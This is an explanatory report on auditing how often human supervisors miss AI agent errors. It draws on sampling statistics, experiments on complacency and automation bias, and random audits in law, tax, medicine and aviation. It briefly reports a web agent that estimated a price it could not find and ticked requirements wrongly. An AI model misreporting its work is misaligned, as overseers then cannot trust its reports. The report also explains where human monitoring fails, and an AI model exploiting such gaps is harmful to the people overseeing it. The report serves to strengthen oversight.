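The binomial formula doesn't include the total number of sessions. If 3% of sessions contain an error, a session drawn at random has a 3% chance of containing one, whether it comes from ten thousand sessions or a million. Reading more sessions narrows the interval, but reading four times as many only roughly halves its width. If reviewers in the earlier example read 1,600 sessions instead of 400 and again found errors in 3%, the interval would shrink from 1.6%–5.2% to 2.2%–4.0%.

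The percentage of sessions read begins to matter when reviewers read a large part of the batch, because fewer sessions remain uncertain. NIST's formula assumes that the batch is much larger than the sample. If reviewers read 400 of 9,100 sessions, the interval is only about 2% narrower than the binomial calculation gives, but if they read 400 of 800, it is about 30% narrower.

That gain applies only to the batch itself. The textbook chapter makes the same distinction between an isolated batch and a continuing stream of batches, and uses the binomial formula for the stream. If a team reads all 200 of its sessions and finds six with errors, the error rate for that batch is exactly 3%, but the interval for the error rate in the agent's future sessions is still 1.1% to 6.4%. A small team deciding whether to keep trusting its agent therefore remains fairly uncertain even after reading every session.

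### A worked example with 10,000 sessions

In a hypothetical quarter, a company's staff run 10,000 agent sessions. They intervene in 900 and catch a real error in 600 of those. Reviewers read a random sample of 400 of the other 9,100 and find a missed error in 12.

The residual error rate is 12/400, or 3%, with an exact interval of 1.6% to 5.2%. Across all 9,100 uninterrupted sessions, that rate implies about 273 with a missed error, and the interval is about 142 to 472. Each sampled session represents 22.75 uninterrupted ones, so changing the verdict on one sampled session changes the estimated total by about 23.

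The miss rate compares those 273 sessions with the 600 in which somebody caught the error. If U is the number of uninterrupted sessions, e the residual error rate and C the number of sessions with a caught error, then:

miss rate = (e × U) / (e × U + C)

Here the miss rate is 273 / (273 + 600), or about 31%. Since the miss rate always rises when e rises, putting the ends of the interval for e into the formula gives the ends of the interval for the miss rate, 142/742 and 472/1,072. So the audit shows that staff overlooked between about 19% and 44% of the sessions that needed them. That range is wide, but reading 1,600 sessions instead of 400 and finding the same 3% would narrow it to about 25% to 38%.

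| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Residual error rate | 3% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Uninterrupted sessions with a missed error | 273 | 142 to 472 |
| Miss rate, if exactly 600 errors were caught | 31% | 19% to 44% |

Teams A and C had the same residual error rate but different miss rates. One company's miss rate can also change over time while its residual error rate stays the same. If staff intervene in only 300 sessions next quarter and catch 200 errors, and the residual error rate stays at 3%, about 291 of the 9,700 uninterrupted sessions contain a missed error and the miss rate is 59%.

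### Why the 600 needs an audit too

The intervention logs give the company its 900, but reviewers have to sort the warranted interventions from the needless ones to get the 600. The miss rate depends heavily on how many they count as warranted:

| Interventions that caught a real error | Miss rate, with 273 missed |
|---|---|
| 300 | 48% |
| 600 | 31% |
| 900 | 23% |

A company that counts every intervention as a catch gets the lowest miss rate the data allow, which makes its supervisors look better than they are. This doesn't affect the residual error rate, which is calculated only from uninterrupted sessions.

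Reviewers can also sample the interrupted sessions. Suppose they read 150 of the 900 and judge 100 interventions warranted. Their estimate is still 600, but the exact interval for the proportion is 58.5% to 74.1%, so the real number could be from about 527 to 667. Pairing the fewest missed errors with the most caught errors, and then the reverse, gives a miss rate of 18% to 47%. This range errs on the safe side. It is a little wider than a proper 95% interval, since both samples would have to mislead in the same direction at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the same problem with the rule of three, where combining several pessimistic limits gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5%.

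If reviewers read these sessions to the end, they can also count errors that a supervisor missed after an earlier correction. The figure of 273 excludes those errors.

### What the calculation assumes

The figures above hold only if every uninterrupted session had a chance of being drawn. Agents often run unattended overnight or inside other software, and a company may keep no usable logs of those runs. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,100 sessions had no usable logs and the reviewers drew their 400 from the other 8,100. The 3% describes only those 8,100. If a fifth of the unlogged sessions contained a missed error, the total would be 443 sessions with a missed error instead of 273, and the miss rate would be 42%. Reading more of the logged sessions would not reveal these errors. *ASSERT* makes the same point about audits of test conversations, that a larger sample narrows the interval but does not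 extend the result to situations that were never in the pool.

The sample has to be random. Dodge and Romig describe drawing numbered chips, one for each piece, from a thoroughly mixed bowl. A computer can now do this with a list of session identifiers. Reviewers should not swap a long or tedious session for an easier one, since long sessions offer more chances for error. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends giving auditors wide discretion to pick what looks important or risky, but drawing a portion of audits at random so that trends are meaningful. Reviewers can use both kinds of audit if they calculate the error rate from the random portion alone.

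The binomial formula also assumes that sessions are drawn independently. Drawing individual sessions from the full list comes close enough to this, even if some users have far more errors than others. The assumption fails if an auditor draws 20 users and reads 20 sessions from each, because one user's sessions tend to fail for the same reasons. Those 400 sessions may provide little more information than a few dozen drawn individually. *ASSERT* similarly warns that its intervals may be too narrow for test cases built from one template.

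Reviewers must also settle the sample size before they start, or follow a rule that accounts for further draws. Suppose an agent has a true residual error rate of 3%. A team that reads 100 sessions has about a 5% chance of finding none with an error. If it discards any sample that contains an error and draws a fresh one, up to three samples in all, its chance of getting a clean sample to report rises to about 14%. Some of Dodge and Romig's plans allow a second sample, but they add the chance of passing on the second sample to the consumer's risk.

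Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Dodge and Romig state the assumption that an inspector never overlooks a defect, which may be nearly true when testing lamps on a bench. Reviewers reading forty steps of an agent's work will overlook some errors and see others that aren't there, and the exact interval doesn't account for either kind of mistake. The 2026 ISO standard has a clause on inspection errors.

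## Experiments on how often supervisors miss failures

In an experiment, researchers can choose where failures will occur and count how many the participants miss. Recordings of ordinary work don't allow this. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with a web-browsing agent. The log marks each time a person paused the agent or took over, and one group of users rarely did either. Nobody had planted errors in the tasks, so the log can't show how many this group missed. The researchers also left this group out when they trained a model to predict when users would step in. Such a model learns when people intervene, which may differ from when they should.

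### Missed failures in the cockpit

The first experimental evidence came from aviation research. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system for failures while they did other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at noticing failures. The researchers called this effect automation-induced complacency, meaning that people check a system less when it performs steadily.

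When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied. People could evidently see these failures when they looked, but missed them when other tasks kept them busy. A developer who runs three agents at once, as more than a tenth of Codex users do at some point each week, has to divide their attention in much the same way.

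Related research studies people who rely on computers to monitor a system and recommend actions. They can make omission errors, missing a problem because the computer did not point it out, or commission errors, following a wrong recommendation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999). Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it had a far lower response rate than those using only the instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

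*Automation* compares people who worked with a computer aid to people who did the same tasks without one. Both groups faced exactly the same events, so the researchers could attribute the omission errors to the aid instead of a general tendency to complacency. The aid's users did modestly better on all the other events. A manager who compared only the two groups' average performance could therefore easily conclude that the aid was an improvement and never learn about the new kind of error.

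Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency and automation bias, its term for the tendency behind omission and commission errors, as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. It found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

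### A coding agent with silent defects

Inattention explains missed warning lights better than it explains missed errors in code that looks right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers who each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, working on one task at a time with nothing else to watch. All had at least basic Python, and 23 rated themselves intermediate.

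The agent edited the file directly. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the list of requirements and question the agent. Each function had to pass a set of hidden checks before participants could submit it, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. In each of two rounds, one function was correct, one had a defect that made the checks fail, and one had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. A comment explained the problem whenever the checks failed. The order of the three functions varied between participants, and everyone saw the results of their first three solutions before the second round.

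Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They went beyond the compulsory check in all but six of the 71 tasks, but their additional checks often couldn't have exposed the defect. For example, one function had to total a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

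| Stage reached in tasks with a silent defect | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the compulsory one | 33 | 32 |
| A check aimed at a risk in the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| A result that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Defect recognised | 11 | 19 |
| Defect fixed by this route | 9 | 17 |
| Defect fixed by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants left 43 defects in the code. In six cases the participant relied on the compulsory check alone, and in 23 the participant added only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five, the participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five, the participant's test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't understand the result. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

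Those last four are arguably not missed errors, since the supervisor noticed them. Excluding them lowers the miss rate for silent defects from 61% to 55%. A supervisor who kept looking at the screen could still have made almost any of the other mistakes, so telling developers to pay more attention would probably help less here than in a cockpit.

Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in a task called Conflicts. The overall miss rate therefore depends on which defects the researchers chose, and it would have been much lower if all six tasks had been like the billing one. If the standard for a competent supervisor is an ordinary developer following the session, it is doubtful that a defect which 92% of programmers leave in place warranted an intervention.

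Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share fixed.

The improvement in the second round seems to conflict with the finding that practice and instruction don't cure complacency. Participants checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. They had also just learned how many of their first three solutions had failed. One participant said that this result "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Few developers get a list of their missed errors after three tasks, so the second-round figure may apply more to programmers who expect a trap than to programmers in general. Learning and differences between the tasks may also have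 contributed to the improvement.

### Confidence and visible failures

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived. The average rating in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Seeing their first-round results barely changed this. A team that audited only the work its developers rated 3 or below would have read nine of the 43 defective functions.

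Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was a little more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and left the other in place, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, because people who habitually gave high scores did not necessarily check more than people who gave low ones.

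Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether a participant had dealt with the silent defect. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they dealt with it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But part of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so a long session doesn't by itself indicate careful supervision. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably predict whether someone would find a defect.

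Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Overall it didn't, as participants fixed about 40% of silent defects both before and after the failed checks. Timing seemed to matter, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the task right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

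A single success may thus be enough to restore a developer's trust, but the evidence is thin. Only six people contributed to the 9.1%, and the exact interval for 1 in 11 (0.2% to 41%) overlaps the one for 12 in 24 (29% to 71%). The difference was still statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The paper calls the finding suggestive, which seems right.

### Agents that browse the web

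Programmers can check an agent's work by running the code, but people who ask an agent to look something up often have only its account of where it looked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for agents that use a browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

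The participants in the first study ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct figure.

In the second study, participants judged finished runs, as though they had set the task and come back later. Two thirds of the answers were wrong. The researchers compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done:

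| Summary shown | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with linked evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements met and assumptions made | 65% | 100% |

The tasks differed between the three displays, so the ranking is tentative. Participants' explanations are more informative. Many who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible series of steps can still include a misread page or an omitted condition. The flowchart showed the process most clearly, and the participants who used it found the fewest errors.

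For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and compared it with the ordinary display. Participants found errors faster with the new interface but judged only slightly more answers correctly, 77% against 73%. When they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements raised confidence even where the agent had ticked a requirement wrongly. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants, but people in the coding study also felt sure of work they had checked badly.

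### Physicians with a failing diagnostic system

Medical experiments test the same kind of supervision on people with years of professional training. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions led to commission errors, reducing the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

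Teaching doctors about AI may not stop them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan whose 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% of them did. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the errors' effect.

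In both studies, the AI's errors were scattered among correct suggestions. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice a system that was breaking down. Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, although the paper calls the whole group physicians. An AI also classified each recording, and the instructions said that it had been 96% accurate in validation. It was actually right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its visual display also came from different recordings, as a further sign of malfunction.

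Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, every wrong answer in the last block (42%) agreed with the AI, though participants would have made some of those mistakes without it.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer. This did not help, although many people recommend it as a way to make supervisors form an independent view. In the last block, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's unassisted accuracy had stayed steady and was higher than its final accuracy, so some participants must have switched from the correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

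After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the system's reliability unprompted, and 18 said they had noticed a change when the researchers asked directly. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. In the group that answered first, initial confidence dropped although initial accuracy didn't. The paper tentatively suggests that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. If supervisors of agents react similarly, asking them whether the agent has got worse would be a poor substitute for reading its sessions.

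### Why these are not field rates

All these experiments found substantial numbers of misses, among different kinds of people and with different tools. The exact percentages are hard to apply to everyday work, mainly because the AI was wrong so often:

| Work that participants judged | Share in which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| Python functions, as the agent first wrote them | 4 of 6 |
| Web answers in the final browser study | 2 of 4 |
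| Mammograms | 12 of 50 |
| Written cases, for physicians given flawed advice | 3 of 6 |
| Heart recordings | 20 of 40 |

Researchers have little choice but to make failures common in these experiments. If a coding agent failed in 1% of tasks, 36 programmers doing six tasks each would see about two failures in total, too few to measure how often people miss them. But frequent failures also change how people behave. People become complacent when a system works steadily, and participants in the coding study fixed far fewer silent defects right after a task the agent had done correctly. Both results suggest that people who supervise a reliable agent for months will miss a larger share of its errors than people in an hour-long experiment.

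Low stakes, by contrast, can make participants miss more failures in experiments than they would at work. A participant in the coding study said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that a high-stakes one would get more checking. Developers also have more to gain from finding a defect in their own product than in a practice function, and they usually know the surrounding code better. But people who know that researchers are watching may look harder than they would at work. Nobody has measured the net effect of these influences on supervisors of agents, so it isn't safe to treat the laboratory figures as an upper or lower limit.

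The experiments also end before later corrections can happen. The coding study counted a defect as unresolved if it remained when the programmer handed over the function. At work, a developer may run the program the next morning, see a wrong total and go back to the agent. In the SWE-chat logs, developers pushed back after almost half of their prompts, usually without having interrupted the agent, so a good deal of correction happens at this later stage. An experiment that ends at the handover will overstate how many errors survive in real use, at least for errors that become apparent when someone uses the result.

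Participants in the coding study judged a single function, while a typical Claude Code session contains about forty actions. A longer session gives supervisors more places to overlook an error, but also more chances to spot its effects later.

The residual error rate depends on how often the agent goes wrong as well as how often supervisors miss its errors, so even a miss rate that transferred perfectly would not be enough to calculate the residual rate. Suppose supervisors miss 60% of bad sessions and never intervene needlessly. If the agent makes a serious error in 20 of 1,000 sessions, they catch 8 and miss 12, so the residual error rate is 12 in 992 uninterrupted sessions, or 1.2%. If it makes one in 200 of 1,000 sessions, they miss 120, and the rate is 120 in 920, or 13%. The team would therefore also need to know the agent's error rate in the team's own work, which experiments can't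 measure when researchers plant the errors.

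## Random audits of unflagged cases in law, tax, medicine and aviation

Outside the laboratory, nobody plants errors for auditors to find, so they have to search cases that raised no alarm. Lawyers, tax authorities, hospital researchers and airlines have done this for years. Their methods differ in who reviews the cases, how they draw the sample and what they accept as proof of an error.

### Documents that a search left behind

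In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. A company may hold hundreds of thousands of emails, so its lawyers usually pick out the likely ones with search terms or with software that predicts relevance. In an elusion test, as the law firm Sidley explains, the side handing over the documents reviews a random sample of the "null set", which contains the documents that matched no search term and those that its reviewers read and judged irrelevant. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant.

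Sidley's explanation comes from its summary of Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a patent dispute over a neck fan. The companies disagreed about whether Deal Genius had handed over all the emails it should have, and an order they both agreed to required Deal Genius to run an elusion test. According to the decision on FindLaw, the null set held 590,706 documents. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of them, found two relevant ones and gave them to O2COOL.

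That is an elusion rate of 0.08%. Scaled up to the whole null set, it means the search missed about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,780. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many the search found. If Deal Genius had already handed over 10,000 relevant documents, the search found about 95% of the total. If it had handed over 500, the search found only about half. The elusion rate is the same in both cases because it divides the missed documents by the size of the null set. Half a million newsletters and calendar invitations in that set will keep the rate low even if the search missed a large share of the relevant documents.

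Lawyers use "recall" to mean the share of relevant documents that a search finds, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Most agent sessions need no intervention, so the residual error rate can be low even when the miss rate is high. Team C in the earlier example had a residual error rate of only 1%, even though nobody was watching its agent.

Elusion tests are popular because relevant documents are often rare, as the e-discovery association ACEDS explains in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*. If one document in 200 is relevant, a random sample of 400 from the whole collection will contain about two relevant ones, too few to show what share of the relevant documents the search found. Reading a random sample of 400 documents that the search discarded at least gives a usable upper limit on how many relevant documents it missed.

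The same post defines the test more narrowly than Sidley does, as a sample of documents "not slated for production or human review". The test therefore can't find a relevant document that a lawyer read and wrongly rejected. Another post on the association's blog, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. Documents wrongly marked relevant inflate the count of what the search found, just as counting every intervention as warranted inflates a company's count of catches. An agent audit also needs to define the set it samples from, and that set should include sessions that an automated reviewer flagged and a person then cleared.

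### An elusion test on reports of agent failures

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, applied the equivalent of a lawsuit's elusion test to a research collection. To classify the ways AI agents fail the people who use or encounter them, they started from two public databases of AI incidents with 3,754 records in total. They retrieved likely records by looking up the incidents linked to 98 agent products, taking every record with an "agentic" tag, and searching the titles for "agent" and "bot". They then screened the results against news reports and other sources.

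To see what the search had missed, reviewers drew a random sample of 280 records it had not retrieved and screened them by the same criteria. They found 23 that belonged in the collection.

| What happened to the record | Records | Relevant incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and kept | 695 | 695 |
| Retrieved and rejected after screening | 255 | Taken as none |
| Retrieved and removed as a duplicate | 29 | Already counted |
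| Never retrieved | 2,775 | About 228 (23 in a sample of 280) |

The elusion rate is 23/280, or 8.2%. Applied to the 2,775 unflagged records, it implies about 228 missed incidents, so the search found 695 out of roughly 923, or 75% (95% interval about 67% to 83%). The 8.2% figure alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the search had found over 90% of the incidents. If there had been ten times as many unflagged records but the same 228 missed incidents, the elusion rate would have been about 0.8%, though the search would still have missed a quarter of the incidents.

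Wang and colleagues concluded from the sample that their list of 12 failure types was complete, even though their search was not, because each of the 23 missed incidents fitted one of the types. That is a sensible use of the sample, but 23 incidents can't rule out a rare type. A type that made up 5% of missed incidents would be absent from such a sample about 31% of the time. The missed incidents may also differ from the others, which matters for estimating how often each type occurs. The search relied on somebody having called the system an agent or named a known agent product, so it would tend to overlook failures of agents that nobody recognised as agents. Similarly, missed errors in agent sessions probably differ from caught ones, because supervisors catch the errors that are easy to see.

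The 75% also has two smaller weaknesses. The 228 may be slightly too high, because the records that the search never retrieved may include duplicates across the two databases, as about 3% of the retrieved records did. The number of missed incidents may also be too low, because nobody drew a fresh sample from the 255 rejected records to check them. Two researchers independently screened the same 50 candidates and agreed well (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but they divided up the rest, so only one person judged most of the rejected records. If 5% of the rejections were wrong, the screening missed about 13 more incidents.

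### Tax returns and examiners who miss things

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a stratified random sample of individual returns through its National Research Program, dividing the returns into groups and drawing at random from each. This helps it estimate how much tax goes unpaid, including on returns that look in order, which audits of suspicious returns can't show. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports that the IRS estimated the total shortfall at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, with more than half coming from individuals who understated the income tax they owed.

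Errors can be harder to recognize in a tax audit than in a lawyer's review of emails, because the examiner may have to discover cash payments that appear in no document. A 1976 study was the last in which IRS auditors worked without the information returns that third parties such as employers and banks send in. The IRS later compared those documents with what the auditors had found. According to an IRS research paper, the auditors had missed $2.28 of the unreported income shown on the documents for every $1.00 they detected, which means they found about 30% of it.

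For some years the IRS simply multiplied part of what its examiners found by a fixed number. From tax year 2001 it used detection controlled estimation, a technique that the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed. The technique treats each audit result as the product of two unknowns, the amount that the taxpayer failed to report and the share of it that the examiner found. One audit can't separate the two, but many audits by different examiners can. Suppose that a group of similar returns understates income by an average of T dollars, and that examiner j finds a share s_j of whatever is there. Examiner j's average finding is then:

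average finding = s_j × T

T is the same for everyone who audits returns from the group, so any difference between examiners' averages reflects their detection rates. Setting the best examiner's share at 100% fixes everyone else's. In a hypothetical office with three examiners who audit equal numbers of returns:

| Examiner | Average found per return | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6,000 | 100% |
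| B | $4,000 | 67% |
| C | $2,000 | 33% |

The office found an average of $4,000 per return, but the corrected estimate is $6,000. The real calculation uses a statistical model to allow for differences between returns, and works through the tax form by line or group of lines. It generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, because an examiner with fewer could look like the best just by drawing the worst returns.

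The correction nearly doubles the official estimate of what individuals underreport:

| Tax lost through individual underreporting, 2014–2016 (annual average) | As examiners found it | After the correction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All income types, credits and deductions | $145 billion | $278 billion | 92% |
| Sole proprietors' income | $34 billion | $80 billion | 135% |

The extra $133 billion is more than a quarter of the $496 billion shortfall, and some of the unease about the method comes from the fact that no examiner found it. IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the correction is too large or too small. It will be too small if some kinds of evasion escape every examiner, because the "best" examiner is only the best of those available. It may be too large if examiners sometimes report evasion that isn't there, because the method can then scale up the mistake.

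A small pilot gave some evidence that examiners share blind spots. Two IRS groups, one that does the research programme's audits and one that specialises in very wealthy taxpayers, independently reviewed returns with total positive income above $30 million. The specialists generally identified different potential problems. If the research programme's examiners never find those problems, the correction leaves them out too.

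GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why its examiners miss so much. The examiners' managers had not heard of the correction, and the researchers who calculated it did not tell them where examiners were weakest. According to GAO, by July 2025 the IRS was working with an outside group on a new method, with a publication planned for summer 2026. Barry Johnson, who set up the current IRS research programme on detecting underreported tax, describes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* how the update to the wider tax gap estimates, due in fall 2025, was delayed while the agency's chief executive questioned whether the figures were useful. The research sample has also shrunk, from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to some 14,000 a year in the early 2010s and an expected 4,000 a year now, which makes it harder to compare examiners.

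IRS officials told GAO that they can't test their correction for missed errors in the field because the IRS may not audit the same taxpayer twice. Two reviewers can read the same agent session, however, and the errors that only one of them finds are direct evidence of how much a single reviewer misses. If each session has only one reviewer, a team can still compare reviewers as the IRS does, provided it assigns sessions at random. If the hardest sessions always go to the most experienced reviewer, the team can't tell whether that person finds more errors because of skill or because those sessions contain more.

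The 1976 comparison suggests a further check against records that neither the taxpayer nor the auditor produced. People also report income more honestly when such records exist. They misreport about 1% of income that third parties report fully to the IRS and about 55% of income with little or no such reporting. For an agent session, the equivalent might be the mail server's list of sent messages or the database's log of deletions. An auditor who compares a sample of sessions with those records can find errors that the session log describes wrongly or leaves out.

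### Hospital records and voluntary reports

Hospitals ask staff to report incidents in which care harmed a patient. Like interruption logs, these reports depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing to act. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, tested how much such reports leave out. They randomly sampled 795 adult patients who had stayed more than a day in October 2004 at three large American teaching hospitals. They chose hospitals with well-established safety programmes, where reporting should have been better than average.

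They then looked for harm to those patients in three ways. They collected voluntary reports from the hospitals' own reporting systems and used software to search the discharge codes for a set of official safety indicators. Trained reviewers also read the records with the Global Trigger Tool, a checklist of clues such as an abrupt order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote. A clue is not proof of harm, so a reviewer who finds one reads on to check whether care harmed the patient. Four non-physician reviewers did the first reading, and two physicians did the second.

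| Method | Harmful events found | Of these, events that ended in death |
|---|---|---|
| Record review with the checklist | 354 | 4 |
| Indicators from discharge codes | 35 | 4 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 393 | 8 |

Care harmed a third of the patients, and staff had voluntarily reported about 1% of the harmful events. They had reported none of the eight events in the most serious category. At one of the hospitals, staff had reported nothing, while the other two methods found 174 events, so ranking incidents by their reported seriousness would not have helped there.

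At the same hospital, a separate team led by a physician reviewed everything on file about each patient, including earlier health history and billing data. Compared with that review, the checklist identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm and wrongly flagged none. But the fuller review also relied on documents, so both methods would miss harm that nobody wrote down. Classen and colleagues expected the true rate of harm to be higher for that reason. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the checklist, paid for part of the study, and every author had some affiliation with the institute.

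A recent study in Portugal found a similar gap. Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras (2025), in *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety*, sampled 360 records at random from four internal medicine wards. Two nurses read each record independently and settled their differences, with a physician to arbitrate. Reading a record took 27 minutes on average. The nurses found 564 adverse events that arose in hospital, about eleven times the 50 in the voluntary reports.

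That ratio depends on what counts as an event. The 564 include 84 uses of physical restraints and 81 readmissions within 30 days, which the checklist lists as clues to possible events. A readmission may only mean that a chronic illness got worse. Without those two groups, the ratio falls to about eight to one, which is still large. The Portuguese team also replaced incomplete and illegible records with others from a reserve list, and acknowledges that this may have removed the more complicated cases. Discarding agent sessions with damaged logs could bias an audit in the same way.

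In the largest recent study, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed the records of a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and identified 299 harmful events. The office then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each one. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) reports that the hospitals gave answers on 266 events. They had captured 94 (35%) and had not captured 49%. The inspectors couldn't tell for the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. A 2012 study by the same office found that hospitals failed to capture 86%.

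Hospitals seem to have improved, though they still miss a great deal. But the 49% mixes events that staff failed to notice with events they may have noticed but did not record. In 46% of the uncaptured cases, staff did not think the event was harm, and in another 18% the hospital did not normally record such events. HHS OIG explains that the hospital was often using a narrower definition of harm than the inspectors. In those cases, staff may have seen the event and regarded it as a known side effect.

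With AI agents, too, a reviewer will sometimes mark an error where the supervisor saw the action and thought it acceptable. Better monitoring would not have changed that outcome, but agreeing on what counts as an error might have. Auditors can distinguish these disagreements from errors the supervisor didn't notice by asking a sample of supervisors, soon after the session, whether they noticed the action and what they thought of it.

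Hospitals also fail to report some of the events they notice. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured, they were required to report 15 to federal or state authorities and reported five. A company that counts only the agent errors its teams report to a central office will count fewer than the teams noticed.

These ratios vary between studies. A 2016 systematic review, summarised in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, put voluntary reports at about 4% of what checklist reviews find. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) started from the problem that rates of harm vary widely between studies. The Portuguese nurses agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92), but the average kappa across the studies in an earlier review was 0.65. A hospital therefore cannot apply a multiplier from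 another study to its own incident reports. It has to read a sample of its own records, and so does a team that runs agents.

### Observers on ordinary flights

Airlines learn from accidents and from the incidents that pilots report, but neither source includes mistakes that had no consequences. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), an observer sits in the cockpit on an ordinary flight and records what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it. A research group at the University of Texas developed the method. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain that crews make errors and meet threats such as bad weather every day, so the important question is how they manage them. The *LOSA Manual* from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, recommends the audits to manage human error throughout the industry.

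Observers are useful in an audit of missed errors mainly because they can record errors that the crew never reacted to. Pilots may not know they made such an error, so their own reports can omit it. An airline can use the observers' records to calculate the share of errors that got no response. If observers log 100 errors and crews respond to 60, that share is 40%.

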